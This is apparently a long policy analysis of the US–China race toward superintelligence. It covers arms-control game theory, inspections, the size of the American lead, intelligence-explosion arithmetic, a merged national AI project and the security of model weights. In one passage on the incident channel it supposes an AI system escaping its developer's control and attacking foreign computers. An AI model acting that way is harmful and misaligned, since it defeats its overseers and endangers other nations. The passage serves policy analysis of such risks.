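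Hendrycks and colleagues trust promises much less. They expect states to break a treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force, because armies want the capabilities it would forbid. This disagreement follows from the two games, because information may be enough to keep the peace in a trust dilemma, while a prisoner's dilemma also requires consequences for cheating.

MIRI proposes that governments do more than promise not to build superintelligence. They would first create an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical controls needed to stop frontier AI work everywhere. They could then declare a halt that might last years or decades, while safer uses of AI continued. Barnett and Scher concede that this would be difficult and would delay the benefits of AI. They also concede that it requires central control over computing power, which could help a future dictatorship.

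Countries could instead develop advanced AI together in an international project, as European states do particle physics at CERN, the laboratory near Geneva. In Barnett and Scher's version, the project would take place during the halt and proceed slowly. Other proposals resemble the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international agency would have controlled atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected that plan, and Rendall and his co-authors expect AI proposals to meet some of the same obstacles.

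A joint project with China would have the main safety advantage of a merger without leaving a frightened China outside. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no rivals takes every precaution. Only a project that included China would come close to having no rivals. But it would also give a single organisation control of superintelligence, with no outside competitor. The members would have to agree on who could use it and what would happen if one of them left and took the model weights.

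If all this proves too ambitious, the two countries could still share research on AI safety. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes the same case for sharing methods of controlling AI. Neither country wants the other to lose control of its AI, so each has a reason to share them. Sharing would help even during a race, though governments might hesitate to share safety techniques that also make a model more useful.

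Supporters of racing can reasonably object to any plan for mutual restraint that inspectors may miss a secret project, and that the country that is behind has the most to gain from one. China might cheat to take first place because an agreement would keep it in second. China could then be in a prisoner's dilemma while the United States was in a trust dilemma, and American restraint would give China an advantage.

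Inspection can make restraint the better choice for China even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, as before, that China values racing alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3 and mutual racing at 2. The United States holds back unless it catches China cheating, and then both race. If d is the chance of getting caught, cheating is worth an average of 4(1 − d) + 2d, or 4 − 2d, to China. That is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint when d is more than one half.

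China's weakness also gives it a reason to comply. If it expects to lose an open race, it might value mutual racing at only 1.5, and inspectors would then need only a 40 percent chance of catching it cheating. An American official might still find those odds frightening, because the United States would suffer most if China cheated and got away with it. The official would want inspections much better than that minimum, and some protection in case Beijing miscalculates.

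A lead provides some of that protection. If China were a year behind when both sides stopped, a secret Chinese project might need most of a year to catch up, using hidden chips and electricity, and inspectors would have that time to find it. The lead would disappear if China had already stolen the best American models, so even a US government that wanted an agreement would need to secure its companies' model weights before signing one.

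## Is China racing, and is there a prize for coming first?

Whether China would keep an agreement to hold back depends on what its leaders want from AI. Chinese subsidies, cheap models and purchases of Nvidia chips, which American officials often cite as proof of a race, show that China is competing, but not necessarily for superintelligence.

### Four contests under one name

| Contest | What a country does to win it | What coming second costs |
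|---|---|---|
| Market share | Sells good models cheaply and gets others to build on them | Lost sales and influence |
| Military uses | Puts AI into weapons, intelligence and planning | Weaker armed forces, and perhaps a lost war |
| Chips | Makes its own chips and the machines that print them | Dependence on foreign suppliers |
| Superintelligence | Concentrates chips and researchers on the most capable system possible | Permanent domination, if the race narrative is right |

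The contests can call for opposite policies. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares an economic victory to securing oil and a military one to building nuclear weapons. A government that expects a war fought with AI should keep its best systems away from third countries, which might leak them, while one that wants market share should sell to as many of those countries as it can. In November 2026 the Trump administration was both restricting chip sales and promoting AI exports, which makes sense only if it was competing in more than one contest.

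*The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that the competition is fragmenting across many domains, including advanced models and computing infrastructure, and that the two countries are following different paths. The White House's AI Action Plan compares the contest to the space race, but a critique in Lawfare argues that AI has no clear finish line like planting a flag on the Moon. Superintelligence is the best candidate for one, because an AI that could quickly outdo every rival might end the competition. Evidence about the other three contests therefore can't be used as evidence about the race to superintelligence.

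### What China is doing

The evidence of Chinese state support is strongest in the competition for market share. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The two chairmen write that China's leading developers are making heavy losses and keep going with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy described the approach as cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", or making it hard for customers to leave.

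The chairmen compare these models to Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones, which spread through the United States because they were cheap and worked well. The comparison is reasonable, but it describes a commercial rivalry with security risks, since nobody thought Huawei's equipment would let China disarm the United States. The chairmen write that America is "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing uses stolen work to close the gap, which makes China sound more like a follower than a country trying to build it first.

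China's armed forces want AI too. The USCC's 2026 report found that China was seeking Nvidia chips for military AI, according to UA.News. The House committees devote an annex to the Chinese developer Zhipu and the military's Cyberspace Force. But an army can use chips to analyse satellite images or plan supply routes without trying to build superintelligence. Similarly, the Pentagon's purchase of access to Claude for classified work does not prove that it is building superintelligence.

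The Chinese state's effort in chips is large and partly secret. "Silicon to Sovereignty", a chapter of the USCC's 2026 report, describes a Chinese bid to control AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. These machines print the finest patterns on chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The prototype had not yet made a working chip, and the government wanted it to do so by 2028. One person familiar with the work called it China's Manhattan Project. So China does seem to have a centralised crash programme, but its purpose is to make chipmaking machines. American export controls give Beijing a strong reason for such a programme, whatever it plans to do with the chips.

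Chips are the hardest evidence to interpret, because a data centre that serves factories this year can train a more dangerous model next year. Since a chip industry takes years to build and a government can change its aims in a week, someone who distrusts Beijing can reasonably pay more attention to how many chips China has than to how it currently wants to use them.

### Is the state trying to build superintelligence?

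A government that expected superintelligence soon, and thought it would be decisive, would probably gather its scarce chips in one or two places and stop companies from giving away their best work. As far as is publicly known, China has done neither. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu compete with one another and have released the weights of powerful models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race are absent.

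Chinese policy documents are mostly about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for industry, hospitals, schools and local governments to adopt AI, and sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. This fits Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI.

Some evidence does suggest that China is racing. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, said that China should attach importance to developing artificial general intelligence, and in the same sentence called for attention to the risks. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. Since the state helps to finance Chinese developers, it may be funding a race that it hasn't formally joined. But the heads of several American companies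 have the same ambition, and that doesn't show that Washington has a national project.

Most likely, some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence, while the state wants cheap, widely used AI and its own chips. Outsiders can't rule out a secret project. But a large one would need a lot of computing power, which the companies are already short of, so outsiders would probably notice them cutting back on other work.

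Beijing could also change course. The House chairmen mention reports that it has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. They present this as a way to pressure customers who depend on those models, but it would also be a natural early step in a more secretive race. If the state then moved the companies' chips and best researchers into one facility, the case that China was racing to superintelligence would be much stronger.

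### Who promotes the idea of a race

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and his co-authors quote this passage. In 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues published a follow-up paper on technology companies' role in the narrative.

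*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of those colleagues, describes a campaign through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. Examples include a letter from Alexandr Wang, who also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, and an essay against AI safety regulation by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Both men had money in the industry, and the warning is useful to companies that want fewer rules or more government contracts.

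People who profit from a warning may still be right, and some of them probably believe it. Rendall and his co-authors allow for this, but they compare the lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The research on the narrative mainly weakens Washington's consensus as evidence. In 2025, The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argued that winner-takes-all thinking had taken hold among policymakers and most think tanks there. If many officials heard the claim from the same few executives, their agreement is little better as evidence than one executive's word.

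The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in such a race either. It allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if Chinese superintelligence were an imminent threat to America's survival.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. At the end of their September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump said the same day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not share American technology because the country was ahead.

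Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account recorded a pledge to cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. America's new chip rule took effect on the day the leaders met. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, who thinks the party's aim was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

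Xi's call for human control is weak evidence about his intentions, because a leader who was racing would also have good reasons to make it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China is racing, and that China would call for human control 80 percent of the time if it were racing and 95 percent of the time if it weren't. After hearing Xi, the official should lower the chance that China is racing to about 46 percent. An open release of a frontier model should lower it more, because a country that hoped to surprise its rivals would seriously hurt its own plans by releasing one.

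The incident channel is useful whatever each side intends. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked foreign computers, a quick explanation could stop the victim's government from treating it as a deliberate attack.

### How far ahead is the United States?

In September Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people say two. Most published measurements of the models give a smaller figure.

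In mid-2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in cyber skills between Chinese and American models for its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program. It then matched each Chinese model to American models with similar scores and counted the months between their releases. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best American models of February. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that test as a model from November 2025.

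Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) relies on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Lynch's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) summarises the report's comparison of investment.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 trails by 4 months, DeepSeek V4-Pro by 5 |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 trails by just under 7 months, DeepSeek V4-Pro by more |
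| Stanford HAI, users' votes, March 2026 | Best American model leads by 39 points, or 2.7% |
| Lynch, private investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion in the United States, $12.4 billion in China |

The Stanford percentage is hard to interpret because Arena's scale, like that of chess ratings, has no natural zero. The gap is easier to understand as a share of votes. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time, up from about 51 percent in February 2025, when the gap was 5 points. But someone comparing two answers to an everyday question may not notice which model could carry out a month of research. The Stanford report also cites research suggesting that companies can tune models to do well on Arena.

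AISI's method has a different limitation, which is that it only shows how long ago the American frontier was where the Chinese frontier is now. In April 2026, two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. This was after the models that GLM-5.2 matched, but before GLM-5.2 was released. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. It tested only cyber skills, and it may slightly underestimate the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

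Later evidence on those jumps is mixed. Two government institutes, AISI and its American counterpart, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 real vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's engine, and it did far worse than the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The House chairmen, however, cite an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. That would put Zhipu five months behind. Both findings could be correct, since they concern different models, but the second comes from a company that competes with Chinese developers.

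The American advantage looks much larger in investment, at about 23 to one, but that figure leaves out Chinese state money. Lynch reports an estimate that state-backed "government guidance funds" invested $912 billion in Chinese industries between 2000 and 2023, though only some of that went to AI. The USCC found that a significant gap in computing power remained in 2026, mainly because of export controls. Money and chips are also used to develop future models and serve customers, so today's models may not reflect them yet.

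Copying probably explains some of the rest. The House chairmen write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their abilities. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it costs far less than making the original discovery. A company that depends on it can stay a few months behind for years without being able to take the lead. A gap of five months then measures how fast China can follow, and we can infer little from it about how China would do if American companies stopped selling access to their best models.

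Released models may understate the American lead, because American developers sometimes hold back their strongest systems, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But AISI looked only at open models, which may overstate the lead, since the best Chinese model in Stanford's March ranking scored higher than any open one. A lead of between four months and a year seems a fair estimate for the models. The advantage in computing power is probably larger, and could matter more if progress comes to depend on running huge numbers of AI systems as researchers.

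### Could a lead disarm a nuclear power?

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before it could use them. Others worry that an AI system could find every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or design a missile defence that stops every missile.

James Fearon argues against this in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", an essay in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He thinks the defender's countermeasures could defeat such attempts. Some are simple and don't require superintelligence, such as adding decoys, moving launchers more often or building more missiles. James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, thinks AI might make nuclear weapons easier to protect in some respects.

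The attacker would also need to be almost certain of destroying every weapon. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons and its enemy has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average three would survive, and the chance that none did would be about 5 percent. Even at 99.9 percent per weapon, the attacker would have roughly a one-in-four chance of leaving at least one intact. These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A cyberattack that shut down the whole command system could disable every weapon at once, so it is probably the most plausible route to a disarming strike. But the attacker couldn't test it properly beforehand, and could lose its own cities if it failed.

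Physical weapons also take time to build. Suppose a missile defence would normally take five years to design and three to build, and superintelligence makes the design work ten times faster. The system would still take three and a half years. If the leader were one year ahead, its rival would have its own superintelligence two and a half years before the defence was ready. The leader would have to speed up factories and construction as well as research, or rely on software instead.

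Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define an intelligence that, by assumption, we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and his co-authors answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Nobody could have described a virus before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They compare speculation about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

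This is a good reason not to dismiss the possibility, but it doesn't support the confidence a national project would require. If nobody can foresee what superintelligence could do, Aschenbrenner can't foresee that a few months' lead would be enough. *China won't win the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the claim that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage "tremendously underexamined", even though the case for racing depends on it.

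### Inventing AI and using it

A lead might bring economic power instead, as the steam engine did for Britain. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through many industries over decades, and that inventing it first matters less. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States overtook the other great powers economically. Ding attributes this to the large number of ordinary mechanical engineers it trained, who could use new machines in many industries.

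If AI follows this pattern, being six months late with a model would hardly matter, and China's emphasis on adoption would be the better strategy. The United States builds the best models but uses them less than many countries do. Lynch reports that 28.3 percent of Americans had adopted generative AI, compared with 61 percent in Singapore, and that the United States ranked 24th in the world. These figures measure how many people use AI, not how much they get out of it. Still, merging American developers would do little to raise adoption.

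Ding's history may be a poor guide to a technology that can itself help firms adapt to it. A factory owner in 1890 had to hire engineers and rebuild the factory before electric motors paid off. An AI system as capable as a skilled employee could learn the firm's procedures and redesign its own job. Lynch also reports that generative AI reached 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But even a very capable AI system would have to wait for a power station to be finished or a drug trial to end, so adoption of the most useful inventions may remain slow.

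### If AI speeds up AI research

A short lead would matter most in an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes several feedback loops that could drive one. AI could write better AI software, design better chips or help build more chip factories. Only the software loop could plausibly run its course within months, because the others need new machines and buildings. China might do well in a slower explosion that depended on manufacturing.

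Whether the software loop takes off depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose a developer's AI systems do all its research, and each doubling of their efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. The next doubling then takes less time than the last if it needs less than twice as much research, and more time if it needs more than twice as much.

For example, if the first doubling takes six months and each later one needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 4.5 months and the third about 3.4. The table shows how this affects a leader whose rival follows the same path six months behind.

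| Month | Leader's doublings | Rival's doublings | Leader's advantage in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 times |
| 14 | 3 | 1 | 4 times |
| 19 | 5 | 2 | 8 times |
| 22 | 8 | 3 | 32 times |

The lead stays the same length in months, but its value grows enormously. The arithmetic gives infinitely many doublings by month 24, so some limit has to stop them before then. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third 13.5, and the leader is never more than one doubling ahead. Two people can therefore agree that America leads by six months and disagree completely about what that lead is worth.

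Fewer chips would slow the rival further, which is one reason the gap in computing power may matter more than the gap between today's models. But if the rival stole the leader's weights at month 22, it would close most of a five-doubling gap in an afternoon.

The evidence that such an explosion has begun is suggestive at best. Rendall and his co-authors think we are arguably seeing its early stages, because AI coding agents now do a crucial part of the engineering at AI companies. Amodei evidently takes the prospect seriously, since he wants a compulsory pause before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half of those who answered thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. This forecast predates the coding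 agents and concerns what would happen after AI reached that level.

Faster coding doesn't by itself mean much faster research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 40 go on writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 64 days, because the other 60 go on running experiments and deciding what to try next. Progress is then about 1.6 times as fast, which would help the leader but wouldn't make a lead of months decisive. A company claiming that an intelligence explosion was under way would need to show that AI had sped up all the main steps of research and that each new generation of models was arriving sooner for a given amount of computing power. The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure either. There are also serious arguments against the idea of an intelligence explosion, including those in the philosopher David Thorstad's "Against the Singularity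 Hypothesis".

An intelligence explosion doesn't guarantee victory either. Once the leader's software reaches its limits, a rival six months behind on the same path catches up six months later. The leader would have to use that time to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting one.

### What the winner would do next

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks supporters of a race what the United States would do with a lead. Suppose it builds AGI a year before China. China's leaders see that AGI is possible, declare an emergency and start their own project, helped by whatever they can copy. Gwern lists some things the United States could do with its year: attack China's AI programme with cyberweapons, bomb it with United Nations approval, license American AI to China, or simply enjoy rapid economic growth until China caught up.

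The first two options risk nuclear war. The third gives away the advantage of coming first, and the fourth lets it run out. Gwern also thinks it unserious to answer that the AGI will come up with a plan, because its best plan might be one of the options Americans had already refused to carry out.

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but this monopoly did not let it impose its will on the Soviets. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union first, which might have preserved the monopoly, but the government never adopted the idea. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the United States had few bombs at first and a superintelligence might be far more useful than a bomb. But the example shows that a country can hold a great advantage and still be unwilling to do what would make it permanent.

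Aschenbrenner wants the United States to negotiate from strength and then oversee an international regime for safe superintelligence. Rendall and his co-authors find it unclear how this would work. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China wouldn't attack first, and that the United States could then either frighten China into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. An offer to share the benefits might persuade China to accept such a regime with less harm, but the United States could make that offer before anyone had won the race.

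A supporter of racing can also say that the aim is only to stop China from coming first. This more modest case has the same problem. If a year's lead wouldn't let the United States dominate China, it wouldn't let China dominate the United States either, since both have nuclear weapons and both could catch up. The supporter has to point to a difference between the two countries, and the obvious one is that Xi might be willing to use a brief advantage in ways that an American president would not, for example to seize Taiwan. That is a reason for the United States to avoid falling far behind, which it can do without coming first.

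## Would one project widen the lead over China?

Even if a longer American lead is worth having, supporters of a single project still need to show that merging the developers would produce one. A merger would give one team far more computing power, but it would also disrupt the companies' work and might lead China to speed up its own AI development.

### What pooled computing power is worth

Suppose k companies of equal size merge, and the computing power used in training otherwise grows g-fold each year. Pooling multiplies the leading developer's computing power by k at once. A company growing alone would get there after t years, where g to the power t equals k. That gives

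t = ln k / ln g.

*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, puts growth in the compute used for the largest training runs at fivefold a year. Merging four companies with equal compute would allow a training run four times as large, which each company would otherwise take ln 4 / ln 5, or 0.86 years (about 10 months), to reach. After the merger, the project's compute would grow no faster than the companies' did, so the project would stay about 10 months ahead of where they would have been.

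Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a common Nvidia chip. OpenAI had 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. Together they had about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. These estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere between 1 million and 2.5 million.

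The answer also depends on the growth rate used in the formula. OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. The computing power of all AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

| Yearly growth | Four equal companies | The five developers at their estimated sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (largest training runs) | 10 months | 9 months |
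| 4-fold (OpenAI's computing power) | 12 months | 11 months |
| 2.5-fold (AI chips sold) | 18 months | 16 months |

Slower growth makes pooling more valuable, because each company would need longer to reach the combined size on its own. Growth may soon slow, which would strengthen the case for a merger. The five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so they can still grow by taking over chips that others use. Once few of those chips are left, the developers' growth will fall towards that of chip production, unless production speeds up.

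Merging AI developers into one project wouldn't automatically give it ownership of the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so a project that merged them would mostly inherit rental contracts. By Epoch AI's count, five large companies, most of which sell cloud computing, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. Developers can also concentrate chips without merging. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of one xAI data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year.

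### Why the real gain would be smaller

The formula treats computing power as if it all went into one training run. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve customers. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs that produced released models took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing costs. The share was 12 percent at Zhipu and 23 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers. The three companies spent the rest on experiments, artificial training data and models they never released.

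If a merged project kept the same proportions, it would have about four times as much computing power for each purpose, so the formula would still hold. But it couldn't put all that power into one training run, because a bigger model needs more experiments and the project would still have customers to serve. If it stopped serving them, it could roughly double its research computing, which would be worth another five months under the formula. Any single company could do the same, and doing so would lose the income that pays for the chips.

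Some work also has to happen in order, since researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop each generation of models, six for computation and six for steps that more chips can't shorten. With four times the chips, the computation takes six weeks, and the first model arrives 4.5 months early. If each generation needs five times as much computation as the last, and the supply of chips grows to match, the second model arrives about 8 months early and the fourth about 10. The project would need more than three years to reach the full gain of about 10 months, so a supporter who expects superintelligence within two years should assume rather less than that.

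More computing power doesn't always produce a better model, either. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, although OpenAI very likely used less computing power to train it. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models were trained with less than three times as much computation as GPT-4, even though the largest training runs grew much faster. Ten months of growth in computing power may therefore produce more or less than ten months of progress.

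### How large a national project could get

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated what the government could achieve if it pooled private chips and also spent heavily. They took their budget from history. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American output in its peak year, or about $122 billion today, and NASA cost 0.8 percent at the peak of Apollo, or about $244 billion. (The second figure is twice Chessen and Martell's.)

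They assumed that the project would spend $244 billion a year for three years, that a fifth would go on things other than hardware, and that chips' performance per dollar would improve by 30 percent each year. On those assumptions, a 100-day training run could perform about 1.2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations. As a check, they extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and a run of 3 × 10^29 operations. Their final estimate was 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the trend. Pooling alone would account for about one of those years, which is close to the formula's result.

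All those chips in one place would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could supply it. American power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, much of it for data centres. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to give the project's orders priority or take electricity from nearby plants. They expected chips to run short before power did.

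The estimate assumes political support and ample money. Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that a jump of this size leaves little time for trial runs. GPT-4.5 was a far smaller jump, and it still took OpenAI more time and effort than the company had expected.

The budget Berg and Ho assumed for a national project looked enormous in July 2025 but looks modest now. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about four times that budget. OpenAI forecasts that its own data centres will draw more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. If its computing power kept quadrupling each year, it would have the equivalent of about 28 million H100s by the end of 2027, slightly more than Berg and Ho expected for the entire national project. A merged project would have more computing power than OpenAI alone, so pooling would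 still help, but the government's money would add much less than they supposed.

### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo show

The US Army took charge of building the atomic bomb in 1942 and tested one in July 1945. Apollo took eight years, from President Kennedy's announcement in 1961 to the moon landing in 1969. According to *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by the economist Sebastien Laye, private companies helped to enrich the uranium and build the lunar module, but the government planned, scheduled and coordinated everything, and seldom bought parts off the shelf.

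A government can run a huge technical project quickly, and it doesn't have to rely on one method. The Manhattan Project enriched uranium in several ways and also made plutonium, because nobody knew at the start which route would work.

But the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each created an effort that hardly existed before. No investor would have paid for a Moon landing, and the government was the only possible customer for an atomic bomb. Private money already funds frontier AI on a scale that neither project reached. Spending of $1 trillion a year equals about 3 percent of American output, more than seven times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Most of the leading researchers already work at a few companies, so the head of a national AI project would first have to break up teams that work well, whereas General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had to bring scientists together.

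Laye reports that six professional forecasters and five policy experts, at a workshop held by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, were sceptical that the government could manage AI development directly on the Cold War model. Laye himself prefers something like Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme in which the government paid for and coordinated work on COVID-19 vaccines. It produced vaccines within a year while the drug companies stayed separate. He is "certain" that a similar programme could, within a year, produce an AI that does ten years of AI research in one year. That is far more confidence than one precedent justifies, especially because vaccine makers knew what they were trying to make and how to test it.

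### What a merger would cost

The companies would lose time while they merged. Their engineers have written software for different chips. Google designs its own, while Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's as well as Nvidia's. The project would have to decide which model to develop, whose tools to use and who reports to whom. Meanwhile, lawyers would be arguing about how to compensate the owners.

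A single project might also be slower once it was running. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to be more bureaucratic and less innovative. An AI team's speed depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire, which failed run to investigate and when to drop an idea. With several companies, the US advances as fast as the best-run one. A merged project might be run better or worse than that company, and if it were run worse, there would be no American rival to overtake it.

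Fewer independent teams would probably also produce fewer independent ideas, and that loss could outweigh the gain from pooling chips. Around September 2024, researchers found new ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the initial training. If they cut the whole cost of training tenfold, they would be worth ln 10 / ln 5 years of growth under the formula, or about 17 months. A project that overlooked such an idea because its managers preferred another would have lost more than it gained from pooling four companies' chips.

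A merger would clearly help research, since the project could combine every company's secrets. If OpenAI has a better way to train models and Anthropic has a better way to test them, no US developer currently has both. The researchers could also stop repeating each other's failed experiments. These benefits might well matter as much as the chips, but they're harder to measure.

The secrets would be less useful if the people who understood them left. Some would refuse to work for the military, and others couldn't get security clearance. The companies compete fiercely for the rest. Meta offered enormous pay packages when recruiting for its AI laboratory in 2025, and a government pay scale would be a poor substitute. A partnership could let the companies keep setting salaries, as the Harrises' plan would, but it couldn't easily offer start-up shares that might be worth ten times as much in two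 years.

Losing private investors could be the project's most expensive effect. They are paying for data centres because they expect to make money from selling AI. If the project kept its best models secret, much of that income would disappear, and Congress would have to find hundreds of billions of dollars a year or accept slower growth. If the project sold its models, it could keep more of the income, but it would have to serve customers with chips that it wanted for research.

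### How China might respond

Davidson and Hadshar expect China to speed up in response to an American merger and think it might centralise its own developers too. According to the formula, if China merged four equal companies, it would shorten its lag by the same 10 months that the United States had gained. If its chips were spread over eight equal companies, merging them would shorten its lag by more than 15 months. American export controls could stop China from buying more chips but not from putting the ones it has under one management.

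Merging its AI projects would have drawbacks for China too, including the loss of the competition that has produced several strong developers. The American lead would shrink little if China lacked the chips to speed up much, or if, as the Harrises suggest, it is already going about as fast as it can. But their suggestion is hard to reconcile with the view that Beijing mainly wants cheap, widely used AI, because a government with those priorities could do much more to speed up.

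Chinese companies can also keep copying American models. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, according to Denain and Wu. A national project that kept its best models to itself would end this kind of copying, an advantage the formula leaves out. The separate companies could also restrict access, but none of them wants to lose customers to the others.

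China might instead try to slow the United States down. Davidson and Hadshar give a blockade of Taiwan as an example. A blockade would also hurt separate companies, but China would have more reason to attempt one, or the sabotage discussed earlier, if it saw a single project as a threat to its survival.

### Could one project guard its weights better?

Theft of model weights could remove the lead whether there is one project or several. A RAND report on protecting weights (2024), based partly on interviews with 32 experts, defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

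| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Staff need more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers, never on personal devices |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal insiders | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
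| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights sit on a completely isolated network |

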